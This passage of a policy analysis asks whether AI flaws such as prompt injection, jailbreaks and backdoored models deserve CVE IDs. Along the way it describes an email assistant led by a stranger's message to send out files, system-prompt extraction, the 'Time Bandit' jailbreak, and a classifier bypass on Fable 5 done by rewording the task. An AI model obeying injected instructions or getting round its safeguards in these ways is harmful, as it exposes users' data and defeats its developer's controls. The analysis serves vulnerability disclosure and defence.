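The one exception is poisoned training data. An attacker who tampers with the data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve an ID, because the poisoned weights are a distinct item that people can track. But it thinks checking where data and files came from will often be a better answer.

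### How much of the argument holds

The conclusion about malicious files is the hardest to dispute, because a framework has a supplier, a version number and usually a patch. Keller's *No CVE, no problem* cites flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program for running models, that received ordinary CVE records and patches. NVIDIA's proposal would therefore still assign IDs to flaws in NVIDIA's own products, although it would also suit any company that supplies models.

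The claim that a model is working "as designed" is weaker. If a web server copies an overlong input into the wrong part of its memory and lets an attacker take over the machine, it has executed its code as written. Engineers still call this a vulnerability, because the supplier meant the server to do something else. Similarly, a model can apply its parameters as trained and still not work as designed. NVIDIA's first question rightly refers to the model's *intended* function, but the company's verdicts often rely on what the training produced.

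The advice on training data is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safeguards belong outside the model. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy, a family of techniques for adding enough noise that no single person's record has much influence on the result. Developers commonly apply it during training, which changes the weights, so the remedy in that case is a different model.

NVIDIA's second question is about what makes an ID useful, which is not a condition in the CVE rules. The CVE Program does not generally require a flaw to be unique to one product, as its record for the fingerprinting algorithm MD5 shows. A supporter of the narrow policy can still defend the question on practical grounds, because an ID shared by every model does not help tell models apart.

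The exception for poisoned weights may also be too narrow. Neither of NVIDIA's questions concerns the attacker's intentions during training. If a release of a model had a reproducible fault that violated a security property, its users would need the same warning whether somebody planted the fault or it arose by accident. If the two questions were applied consistently, accidental faults would also qualify, provided that other models did not share them.

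CNAs could not adopt the title of NVIDIA's article as a policy, because rule 4.2.3, on technology-neutral assignment, bars them from rejecting a report simply because it concerns a model. They could reject one for lack of security impact, which is closer to what NVIDIA proposes in its first question.

NVIDIA mainly addresses which product should carry an ID, whereas the narrow policy covers what a researcher must show before anyone assigns one. A CNA could agree with NVIDIA and still apply the broad policy to applications, assigning an ID to any security-relevant weakness in them. To reject that approach, supporters of the narrow policy have to argue from the usefulness of records, not from the difference between models and applications.

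### The comparison with databases

NVIDIA supports its position with an analogy to SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If an application inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, an attacker can enter text that changes what the command does. In *blind* SQL injection, the application never displays the stolen data, but the attacker can deduce it one bit at a time from how the application responds. The database answers each query correctly, so NVIDIA concludes that the application is at fault for exposing the database to such queries. By the same reasoning, it holds an application at fault for exposing a model to hostile queries.

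Blaming the application for SQL injection is fair because databases offer a safe alternative. With a *parameterised* query, the developer sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value to look up or store, never as part of the command. Using this interface correctly prevents the attack whatever the visitor types.

Language models have no interface that separates instructions from data as reliably as SQL's does. A developer can label part of the input as an email from a stranger, but the model may still obey instructions in the email. The weakness description in CIRCL's *CWE 1427* says there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" malicious language from the rest of the prompt. An application can filter out some attacks, but an attacker can reword the instruction. It would therefore be unfair to fault a supplier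 for failing to achieve the separation that SQL developers can.

Another database safeguard, limiting permissions, does have a close equivalent for models. If a website connects to its database through an account that can read only the product catalogue, an injected command cannot retrieve customers' passwords. Likewise, the supplier of the email assistant could require the user's approval before the assistant sends files to a new address. The model might still obey the stranger's email, but it could not send the files without that approval. The supplier gave an unreliable component more power than it needed, which is a better reason to assign the ID to the application.

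Permissions are less useful when the secret is in the model itself. A database can show each customer only their own records, but a model that has memorised someone's medical history stores it in the weights that serve every user, and has no setting to control who sees it. The application would have to recognise the history in the model's output and block it.

The analogy works best where a model's output enters conventional software. According to Cisco, CWE's maintainers added AI-related examples from real products to the entries for SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder). If an application passes text from a model straight into a database command, its developer can remove the flaw like any other, by using a parameterised query.

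The analogy matters for assigning IDs because, under rule 4.2.14, products that inherit a flaw get separate IDs only if there was a secure way to use the shared component. NVIDIA's position assumes that applications can use language models securely. That seems right for an assistant whose supplier can restrict its permissions without making it useless, but doubtful for one that has to read strangers' messages and act on private data without asking its user first.

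### The CVE Program's search for guidance

The CVE Program began work on guidance of its own in 2024. In June, following discussions of AI at VulnCon, a conference the Program co-hosts, Board members proposed a temporary working group and a series of blog posts, according to the CVE Program (2024). The result was the AI Working Group. By August it was examining four topics, which the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August describe:

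1. flaws in AI tools, which the group thought straightforward;
2. whether poor output from an AI product is a vulnerability;
3. whether it is a vulnerability if an organisation uses a product trained on, say, medical conditions for business questions and gets poor results;
4. how to record affected versions of AI services that change daily or even more often.

The narrow policy makes the questions about poor output and unsuitable uses easier to settle. Both concern products that work badly without anyone attacking them, so a CNA that required an attacker could dismiss them at once. Under the broad policy, a CNA would first need to establish when a wrong answer affects security.

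In December 2024, a Board member said that guardrails for AI vulnerabilities were urgently needed. Without clear guidelines, outside organisations might define the scope of CVE in AI inconsistently, according to the CVE Program. The working group, which by then had 30 members, had prepared a survey on which AI flaws were "CVE-able". In the new year it was also drafting a document for the Board's review. The CVE Board's minutes for 8 January record that the Board wanted to publish a blog post first, so that formal guidance would not surprise the community.

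The survey's results were mixed, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January, which give no breakdown of the answers. The notes also say that the group was trying to clarify the differences between models, systems, architecture and parameters. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about terms. If one person uses "model" to mean the weights and another uses it to mean a whole chatbot, they could give opposite answers about the same flaw.

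The group published a blog post on 18 February 2025 and then started work on what it called a playbook. In April, the CVE Board heard that the group planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag CVE records that concern AI. In late June, the Board was still waiting for the first draft, which it now expected by 7 July. By then, the group had collected a sample of existing CVE records on AI flaws to discuss with the specialists responsible for CWE and CVSS.

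When the CVE Board discussed the working group's draft playbook on 1 October, members had not settled whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The playbook was intended for organisations that release products with AI features, and it covered problems such as malicious model files and prompt injection. The group's view that most problems arise in applications is similar to NVIDIA's, but the group allows that some flaws may be in models. The working group does not appear to have published the playbook since, so CNAs still have to apply the general rules to AI by themselves.

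Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, reports that the group's early conclusions included a distinction between two results of prompt injection. An injection that essentially gets past a detection mechanism generally should not receive a CVE ID, but one that produces a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data, can. The Board's October minutes list prompt injection as a subject of the playbook but do not include this distinction, so it is best treated as a second-hand report of the group's thinking and not as CVE policy.

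As Keller describes it, the distinction fits the CVE rule on "inherently imperfect" detection techniques. Under this distinction, the email assistant's flaw would get an ID because strangers obtain the victim's data. The chatbot's flaw would probably be excluded if the chatbot's refusals count as a detection mechanism. The REMS flaw, in which a user extracted the assistant's hidden instructions, is harder to classify because those instructions are confidential but not personal data.

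Keller also observes that prompt injections typically do not get CVE IDs, citing as an example seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might exploit to leak personal data. Such issues could qualify under the distinction he attributes to the working group. If both statements are accurate, CNAs were stricter in practice than the group intended.

### The test in the frontier AI pilot

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies makes a more definite test of realism a minimum requirement for participants. OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary CNA status under the pilot in 2026. The pilot concerns the use of AI to find flaws in software and does not settle which flaws in AI systems are vulnerabilities.

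Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. They can't assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA, and they have to give other suppliers 72 hours to have a CNA of their choice assign one. They must also use their AI systems to assess whether the flaw is likely to matter in real configurations. They must not assign an ID if exposing the flaw to untrusted input would require an unsupported or unrealistic installation, even if that installation is technically possible.

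Suppose a program that engineers use to convert their own log files crashes on a malformed file. An administrator could let strangers upload files to it through a public website, but if the supplier doesn't support this and hardly anyone would do it, the crash should not get an ID under the pilot. The CVE Program suggests that participants ask their models whether an environment that exposes the flaw is "guaranteed or even likely", and whether untrusted data could have many effects that are more obvious but less severe. If it could, that may be a sign that the product was never meant for data from strangers.

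The Linux kernel team does almost the reverse, assigning an ID because it does not know how people use the kernel. The approaches differ partly because the kernel's developers are reporting flaws in their own code, whereas the participants in the pilot can find flaws in other people's software faster than its maintainers can review them.

The test concerns whether attackers can realistically reach a flaw, not how much damage they could do. The pilot's goal is for qualifying public disclosures to receive IDs whatever their severity, so a minor leak in a widely used configuration qualifies. Even a flaw that would give complete control does not qualify if attackers could reach it only in an installation nobody runs.

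If CNAs applied this test to flaws in AI systems, it would treat the email assistant and the chatbot alike, because strangers can send text to both in normal, supported use. The model that only summarises people's own notes would not qualify for an ID until another supplier connected it to an inbox. A real attacker can reach the chatbot, so whether its flaw qualifies depends on whether he crosses a security boundary.

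### A plausible attacker, a working exploit, an actual attack

People who ask for a "realistic" attack may want an account of a plausible attacker, a demonstration that an exploit works, or evidence that somebody has already used one against real victims. The narrow policy requires a plausible attacker and some demonstration that he can cross a security boundary, but it doesn't require an attack to have taken place.

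A researcher can establish a plausible attacker by analysis, stating what access the attacker starts with, how he reaches the flaw and what he gains. The CVE Program has traditionally asked for little more than this. In minutes for 29 October 2025, the CVE Board described CVE as "attestation based", so in effect the Program relies on the CNA's word that a flaw exists. Board members worried about unconfirmed reports, including some produced with AI, and discussed encouraging stronger evidence "where practical", such as evidence of exploitability. They also considered a way to show how far anyone had validated a record, separate from the existing tag for disputed records.

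Several speakers at the July 2026 forum wanted researchers to supply a working exploit, which is stronger evidence than a description of one. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said researchers should confirm their findings and provide a credible proof of concept before submitting a report. He had seen AI-assisted reports with fabricated evidence, so a description is not enough until somebody has run the exploit.

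A demonstrated attack on a language model is harder to interpret because the same input can produce different outputs, so the attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A researcher should report how often it worked and under what conditions. Requiring an exploit to work every time would exclude realistic attacks. A success rate of one in fifty would be poor for a conventional exploit, but it could be enough for an attacker who can send the victim fifty emails.

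Demonstrating an attack can also be impractical. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted assistant may be able to test it between two of her own accounts, but not on a company's private installation. A sensible version of the narrow policy would accept detailed analysis instead, as the Board's phrase "where practical" suggests. Otherwise, whether a flaw got an ID would depend on how much access the supplier allowed.

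Knowing whether a flaw has been exploited in the wild, meaning against real victims, is mainly useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. At the forum, Robert Hansen of the firm Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers were using. This is a reason for defenders to focus on the vulnerabilities in use. But if CNAs waited for an attack before assigning an ID, defenders would have no common name for the flaw while they could still prevent the attack.

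GitLab's prompt injection flaw, CVE-2024-3303, received its ID without such evidence. CISA's assessment in the CIRCL record lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". The record also links to a bug bounty report, labeled as an exploit, that outsiders need permission to read.

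## The case for a separate register of AI flaws

The broad and narrow policies both concern what belongs on the CVE list, but some specialists think many AI flaws belong in a separate register. In their view, many important flaws involve no attacker, no defect in the code and no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a hiring tool might rank women below equally qualified men. The supplier and its customers need to know about this flaw, but it gives an intruder no access, and a security team has nothing to patch.

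A separate register is compatible with the narrow policy and fills one of its gaps. NVIDIA would keep bias, memorised training data and similar behaviours off the CVE list and expects application designers to account for them. That will be hard for designers without shared names for problems that others have already found.

### What the CVE definition leaves out

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal. It would set up a procedure for flaws that do not meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The procedure would be similar to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which security researchers warn the supplier about a vulnerability before they publish it. Cattell belongs to AI Village, a group that runs AI security events at the DEF CON hacking conference, and Ghosh and Kaffee worked at Hugging Face, a company that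 hosts AI models.

The main argument for a separate register is that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use. If a report describes an easy way to get any email past the filter, the supplier may have to change how the filter works. A few kinds of output are unacceptable even once, while some flaws show up only across a huge number of outputs, none of them alarming by itself.

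Bias often shows up only in the aggregate. Cattell and his co-authors imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased. Someone then finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. People in that group have to change how they use the model, the supplier should have a chance to correct it, and the auditor should test more groups next time. People disclose security flaws for much the same reasons, although this case involves no attack.

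The proposal also points to a lack of precedent, counting two CVE IDs for flaws in machine-learning systems. One, CVE-2019-20634, concerns a Proofpoint email security product whose scores could help an attacker copy its model. When Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but the flaw did not receive a CVE ID. These cases are weaker evidence for a separate register because both involve an attacker. Clearer CVE guidance could remove that kind of inconsistency, but the hiring tool would still not qualify unless the CVE Program stopped requiring a security impact.

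### Testing a model against its stated purpose

The proposal defines a flaw as "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and ..." of the model's design. The supplier's description of the model, rather than a threat model, therefore determines what counts as a flaw. The definition doesn't mention an attacker or a security boundary.

The supplier would publish that description in an extended *model card*, a standard document that accompanies a model. "Intent" covers what the model is for, who should use it and how well it should perform. "Scope" covers its limits, including known problems that the supplier cannot or does not intend to fix within the next year. For example, the supplier of an image generator might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias, and specify that the generator shows people in various professions at the demographic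 rates found in the United States. The generator would then have a flaw if nearly all its pictures of surgeons were of men.

The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product but not in another. Meta's Llama 2 came with an extensive model card, while Mistral's base model, released for others to adapt and build into their own systems, came with a sparse one. Under the proposal, whole systems would have cards too. A language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for a chatbot that uses the model describes a filter that will block it. Any hate speech that got through would then be a flaw in the chatbot but not in the model.

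This test makes it easy to classify cases in which a user talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden. If the chatbot's card says it refuses such requests, the user has found a flaw, and nobody has to decide whether content rules amount to a security policy.

The outcome may be worse for the email assistant. One of the proposal's sample scope statements excludes prompt injection for a language model with no protections. If the assistant's supplier adopted that wording, it could reject a report that strangers can steal its customers' files.

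A supplier that promises little will have few flaws on this definition. The CVE rules also depend partly on what suppliers promise, as with physical attacks on a laptop, but they recognise violations of an implicit policy too. For general-purpose models, the proposal instead has a "common use" clause, which brings a use that the model's card omits into scope if enough people use the model that way. For example, if many people asked a model marketed for writing advertisements about their medicines, they could report dangerous answers as flaws once this use passed a threshold.

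The proposal suggests reviewing common uses every three or six months, but it does not specify how widespread a use must be to count as common. The supplier would also have considerable influence over that decision, because it is likely to have the best figures on how people use its model.

### Reporting a flaw and settling disputes

Accepted flaws would go on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. The person reporting a flaw would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced, and explain how they contradict the model card. The supplier would check that the samples show what the report claims, then decide whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. The supplier could also reject the report on statistical grounds.

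Another sample card is for a malware detector with a promised false-positive rate of 0.001, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. A customer who scans 10,000 harmless files should expect about ten false alarms. Twelve would be consistent with the promise, while fifty would be strong evidence against it. But fifty would prove very little if the customer had picked files she already knew would confuse the detector.

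In security research, a hand-picked example is good evidence of a vulnerability because an attacker can choose whichever input works best. When there is no attacker, the evidence has to come from a sample that resembles ordinary use, which takes more work to collect.

If the supplier rejects a report, the person who submitted it can appeal to an independent panel. The supplier may show the panel confidential data that refutes the report, and the supplier and panel together decide how much of that data the person who submitted the report may see. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this process differs significantly from how CNAs handle flaws in suppliers' products. They expect few appeals, since finders and suppliers settle most CVE cases between themselves.

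That may be too optimistic for flaws such as political bias. The proposal notes that a model may treat political groups unequally because one group breaks another of the model's policies far more often. A panel would then have to choose between two of the model's stated aims, which is harder than checking whether a program crashes.

Once the supplier or the panel accepts a flaw, the system would keep the samples and repeat the test periodically. This would suit hosted models, because suppliers often change them without telling users and an old flaw may return after an update.

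### A common form for reports

The proposal's first trial was an event at DEF CON in August 2024. The organisers planned to give participants a detailed model card and have them write statistical reports on flaws, with a panel of experts to mediate disputes. Hundreds of people helped test these ideas, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

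Zhu and her co-authors drew on that experience when they worked with 49 experts from 32 organisations to develop FLARE-AI, an online system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, surveys 12 existing reporting systems and finds that organisations rarely share the reports they receive. This matters especially for AI because an attack on one company's model often works on others. A researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations, and many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

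FLARE-AI accepts reports of all flaws and incidents, so people don't have to decide whether they have found a vulnerability. A report on biased output, for example, doesn't have to involve an attacker. The opening questions sort the report, and the form then has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The same report can go to several developers, to security bodies such as CERT and CISA, and to databases of AI incidents. Someone who found the flaw in the email assistant would not have to choose between seeking a CVE ID and reporting it elsewhere.

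This is still mostly a plan. FLARE-AI's developers described it as a demonstration when they released it in July 2026, and only a few organisations had by then agreed to receive reports directly from it.

### Registers already in use

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs the best-known register specifically for AI, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). It covers unintentional failures as well as attacks. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a "report", which documents one occurrence, from a "vulnerability", which describes a recurring type of failure. The register started with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, according to AVID.

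AVID's 2026 relaunch restricted new entries to general-purpose AI and added 277 reports. It added no vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, there is no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. A separate register therefore does not avoid the argument about definitions, but having separate entries for reports and vulnerabilities lets AVID publish evidence while the argument continues.

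The first 58 AVID reports with 2026 numbers each correspond to an existing CVE record, and most of these describe ordinary software flaws. The next 66 concern jailbreaks and prompt injections. Later reports give results from automated tests, including more than 50 on a single model from Moonshot AI, one for each test. AVID's totals are therefore not comparable with the number of CVE IDs, and a thoroughly tested model will have more reports than an untested one.

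GCVE, which CIRCL launched in 2025, covers all kinds of products and lets many organisations issue identifiers independently. GCVE's *Benefits of Becoming a GNA* (2025) states that each numbering authority "determines for itself what constitutes a vulnerability". GCVE requires each authority to have a public disclosure policy and to declare how it operates. Some authorities may publish exploit details immediately, while others share their data only with a restricted group.

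An authority in the GCVE scheme could therefore decide that every jailbreak deserves an identifier, and nobody could overrule it. This allows a flaw to get an identifier even if the supplier is reluctant, but it makes the identifier less informative because two authorities may apply different tests. A reader would have to know both policies to understand why one flaw has an identifier and a similar flaw does not.

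GitHub, the code-hosting service, has a third kind of register. A project's maintainers can publish a GitHub Security Advisory, with its own identifier, as soon as they accept a report. To get a CVE ID, they must instead go to a CNA, prepare the data and wait, as Gooding (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*. Many projects now publish an advisory first and request a CVE ID later or not at all.

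| Register | Admission test | Who assigns | Size and activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Evidence of a failure in general-purpose AI, with or without an attacker | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, from submissions and other databases | 277 reports added in the 2026 relaunch, with further releases planned every one or two weeks |
| GitHub advisories | The maintainers accept a report and choose to publish | Project maintainers | More than 288,000 advisories in a 2026 study, about 8% of them reviewed by GitHub |
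| GCVE | Each authority sets its own | Independent numbering authorities | Has an equivalent for existing CVE IDs as well as its own |

### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw shows what can happen when another identifier is used alongside CVE. People install this open-source AI agent on their own computers, where it can browse the web, manage files and run code. Its maintainers published more than 200 GitHub advisories within three weeks of its sudden rise in popularity in early 2026. Gooding counted 255 by 10 March.

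Many of these had no CVE ID. The security firm VulnCheck listed 170 of them and asked to reserve them through an informal procedure in which one CNA tells the others that it intends to assess a flaw. One OpenClaw maintainer did not reply to VulnCheck, and another wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE turned down the bulk request because the procedure applies to individual vulnerabilities, not to everything from one supplier. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought this was pedantic, given that somebody was offering to do the work.

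The advisories are not good evidence that AI flaws fall outside CVE's scope. Many concern failures to check who may run a command or what a plugin may do, which would fit the CVE definition in any product. The advisories lacked CVE IDs because the maintainers were satisfied with GitHub's system and there were unusually many advisories.

The gap also seems to have narrowed. vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability data, listed 695 CVE IDs for the product on its page *Openclaw*, the most recent from 30 September 2026, although such counts are approximate. One flaw, CVE-2026-28475, also has GitHub and GCVE identifiers. Its record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, lists VulnCheck as the CNA.

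Some advisories still appear without a CVE ID. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) lists only GitHub pages as references for a flaw from July, in which OpenClaw showed users only part of a command when prompting them to approve it. The advisory states that the flaw does not let unauthenticated users run commands. A register can therefore state what an attacker needs without making this a condition for entry.

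### Whether anyone would read a second list

The main objection to a separate register is that scanners and patching rules rely on CVE IDs, so organisations may overlook a flaw that appears only in another register. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) raises this concern about OpenClaw's advisories. Bressers says many groups disregard anything without a CVE ID, which he calls "an annoying reality".

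GitHub's experience suggests that even a large register can go partly unreviewed. Its Dependabot service warns projects when they use a vulnerable component, but it sends no alerts for advisories that GitHub has not reviewed. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories in April 2024. They estimated that clearing them would take about 95 years at the current rate of fewer than six reviews a day. Some advisories also have CVE identifiers, so the total does not show how many flaws were missing from CVE.

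More registers could also bring back the confusion over names that CVE was set up to end. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes another register, called CVE-AI, for openly available models.

Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads CIRCL's security research team, replies that security teams should stop depending on one central source. If GitHub's advisories are public and well documented, he sees little need to give the same flaws CVE IDs. Bressers agrees that this may be the long-term direction and says that more mature security teams already use other identifiers regularly. Jerry Gamblin built a tracker that matches OpenClaw's GitHub advisories to CVE records every hour, so software can help reconcile separate lists. But the tracker covers only one product, and organisations would also have to change any contracts or patch deadlines that refer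 to CVE IDs.

A better reply is that different people need to know about different flaws. Those who need to know about the biased hiring tool are mostly managers, lawyers, auditors and applicants, who do not run vulnerability scanners. A CVE ID would send the report to a security team that could do little about it. The objection is much stronger for the email assistant, because the security team can switch off the feature that leaks files. Listing that flaw only in a separate register would keep it from the people best placed to act.

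US policy has so far favoured existing channels. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI. It also encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms", according to *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company supports the plan and argues that building on systems such as CVE would be the fastest way to get new standards accepted.

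The company wants the CVE Program to go further and catalogue malicious components such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This would change the list's purpose, because a malicious component is a means of attack, not a flaw in a product. VPN Central's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* notes that GitHub already keeps malware advisories as a separate category. Ristig and Hill describe how attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious add-ons to OpenClaw's public repository. Users needed a list of files to delete rather than a patch for each one, so the distinction is useful in practice.

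## Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

AVID can list a jailbreak without deciding whether it is a vulnerability, but a CNA has to decide. Jailbreaks fit the CVE definition awkwardly because the attacker is usually an authorised user, who has a valid account, types into his own conversation and reads the reply. Any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a phishing email that the chatbot wrote.

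### Whose security a jailbreak breaks

A jailbreak does not normally breach confidentiality. When a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a drug, it draws on what it learned in training, and the recipe is nobody's private data. A jailbreak does breach confidentiality if it extracts a patient's medical history that the model memorised, because the patient has a claim to keep that history secret.

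Integrity is a better candidate, since the user has made the service behave in a way its developer did not permit. But the jailbreak changes only the replies in that user's conversation. The next customer gets a chatbot with the same weights and rules. Availability is hardly relevant, because the service keeps running.

The second half of the CVE definition is the violation of a security policy. The policy at issue in a jailbreak is the developer's, but the harm falls on other people, who may never have used the chatbot. Suppliers of conventional software typically promise to keep strangers out of their customers' files, and a flaw hurts those customers. In a jailbreak, the customer is the attacker, and a victim who receives a phishing email written with the chatbot has nothing to patch or switch off.

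Harm to outsiders is relevant because the significant harm provision in rule 4.2.2 does not specify who must suffer it. But harm alone does not establish a vulnerability, since a criminal can use a word processor that works perfectly to write a ransom note.

A user's valid account does not settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability either. An employee who logs in normally and then finds a way into the administrator's pages has exploited a vulnerability, because his login did not entitle him to use them. A jailbreak is comparable if the refusal protects something the user has no right to use, but much less so if the refusal enforces the provider's own rule about what the chatbot will write.

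### Imperfect filters and rule 4.1.6

The best argument in the CVE Program's rules against giving jailbreaks IDs is rule 4.1.6, under which the ability to "bypass inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability. For example, a determined criminal can nearly always write malware that a given antivirus scanner misses. If each miss counted as a vulnerability in the scanner, every new piece of malware could lead to an ID for every antivirus product.

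Chatbots have similar safeguards. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or replies that look harmful. A classifier is plainly a detection technique. Trained refusals fit the rule less neatly because no separate system does the detecting, but the model still has to recognise a harmful request from its wording.

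Few specialists expect either safeguard to become perfect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a mathematical proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. There are endless ways to ask for the same thing, so some wording will always get through.

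Under the rule's two stated exceptions, a bypass may count if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or if its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The exceptions follow the words "for example", so CNAs may recognise others, and the whole rule is only a recommendation.

Vassilev's proof shows that guardrails are inherently imperfect, which is the condition for applying the rule. It doesn't show how much effort a successful attack takes, and that effort varies enormously. A supporter of the broad policy might use the proof to argue that all guardrails are fundamentally ineffective, but then the exception would cover every filter and the rule would never apply.

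*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 comparison of four models published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of this effort. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, in which the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests (CNAS, 2026). For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough to develop one for cyberattack requests alone. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

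A safeguard that can be defeated for $58 is arguably fundamentally ineffective, though the rule sets no threshold. Even if a CNA accepted this, the flaw would be the safeguard as a whole, which would justify one ID for that product rather than one for each new wording that gets past the safeguard.

The second exception is easier to apply. Suppose a filter crashes on a malformed message and the application then passes the message to the model unchecked. The application should have blocked the message when the check failed, and an engineer can fix that like any other bug. The filter did not misclassify the message, because it crashed before classifying it.

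### Refusals as access control

Rule 4.1.6 makes most sense when detection is a second line of defence. Someone who gets malware past an antivirus scanner still has to persuade the victim to run it, or find a flaw in the victim's computer, to gain access. But when a chatbot's classifier is the main barrier between the public and a dangerous capability, anyone who gets past it has the capability at once.

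For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The safeguards that screen requests therefore account for much of the difference between what the public and the trusted partners can do with the model.

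In a later post on these safeguards, Anthropic describes a category of "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, and Anthropic writes that their use differs from a criminal's in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It expects Fable 5's classifier to block such work until the company has better controls for limiting access to "known good actors".

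On this reasoning, a user who gets past the safeguards has gained something reserved for others. That fits the CVE Program's first example of a security impact in rule 4.1.2, "an increase in access for an attacker". The rules also list violation of a security policy "or claim" among the matters that a CNA must judge for itself. A developer that tells the public its safeguards keep a capability from unvetted users has made such a claim.

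However, a classifier does not check who the user is. A normal access control system compares a user's credentials with a list of permissions, and if it works correctly, an outsider without credentials gets nothing. A classifier infers the user's purpose from the wording of the request, so even when it works as well as anyone could expect, it can block a professional and let a criminal through. It is meant to control access, but it works by detection. Rule 4.1.2 concerns the effect of a flaw and rule 4.1.6 concerns the method a safeguard uses, so the two rules can support opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak.

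Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's restrictions, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they simply reworded the task. After learning of the researchers' findings, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another model on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

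Anthropic gives two reasons for regarding the bypass as minor. The first is that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. This is a good reason to treat the bypass as less urgent, but not to deny that it is a vulnerability. A flaw that exposes a private document is still a flaw even if copies of the document are circulating elsewhere.

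The second reason is that the bypass reached only what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user who gets one of these harmless requests answered has bypassed the classifier but obtained nothing Anthropic wanted to withhold. This reason matters more to a CNA, because it means that bypassing the classifier does not necessarily cross the boundary the developer wants to defend.

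Both reasons rest largely on Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an interest in the result. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but said it knew little about the specifics. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. A supplier may therefore fix a bypass without accepting that there was a vulnerability.

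Developers also disagree about what their safeguards should protect. Anthropic does not count techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt as cybersecurity risks, and it publishes these prompts. The REMS flaw, which received a CVE ID, was a system prompt disclosure.

### Two jailbreaks with public numbers

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, published numbered notes on jailbreaks in January and April 2025. The notes are useful evidence because CERT/CC is a CNA and wrote them in the format it uses for ordinary software flaws.

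The first note, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789, 2025), describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which led OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to give instructions on prohibited subjects such as making weapons or drugs. Users could carry it out without logging in by prompting the chatbot directly, or through its web search function, which required an account. CERT/CC warned that criminals could use such a jailbreak to mass-produce phishing emails and malware, and that using a legitimate service would help them hide.

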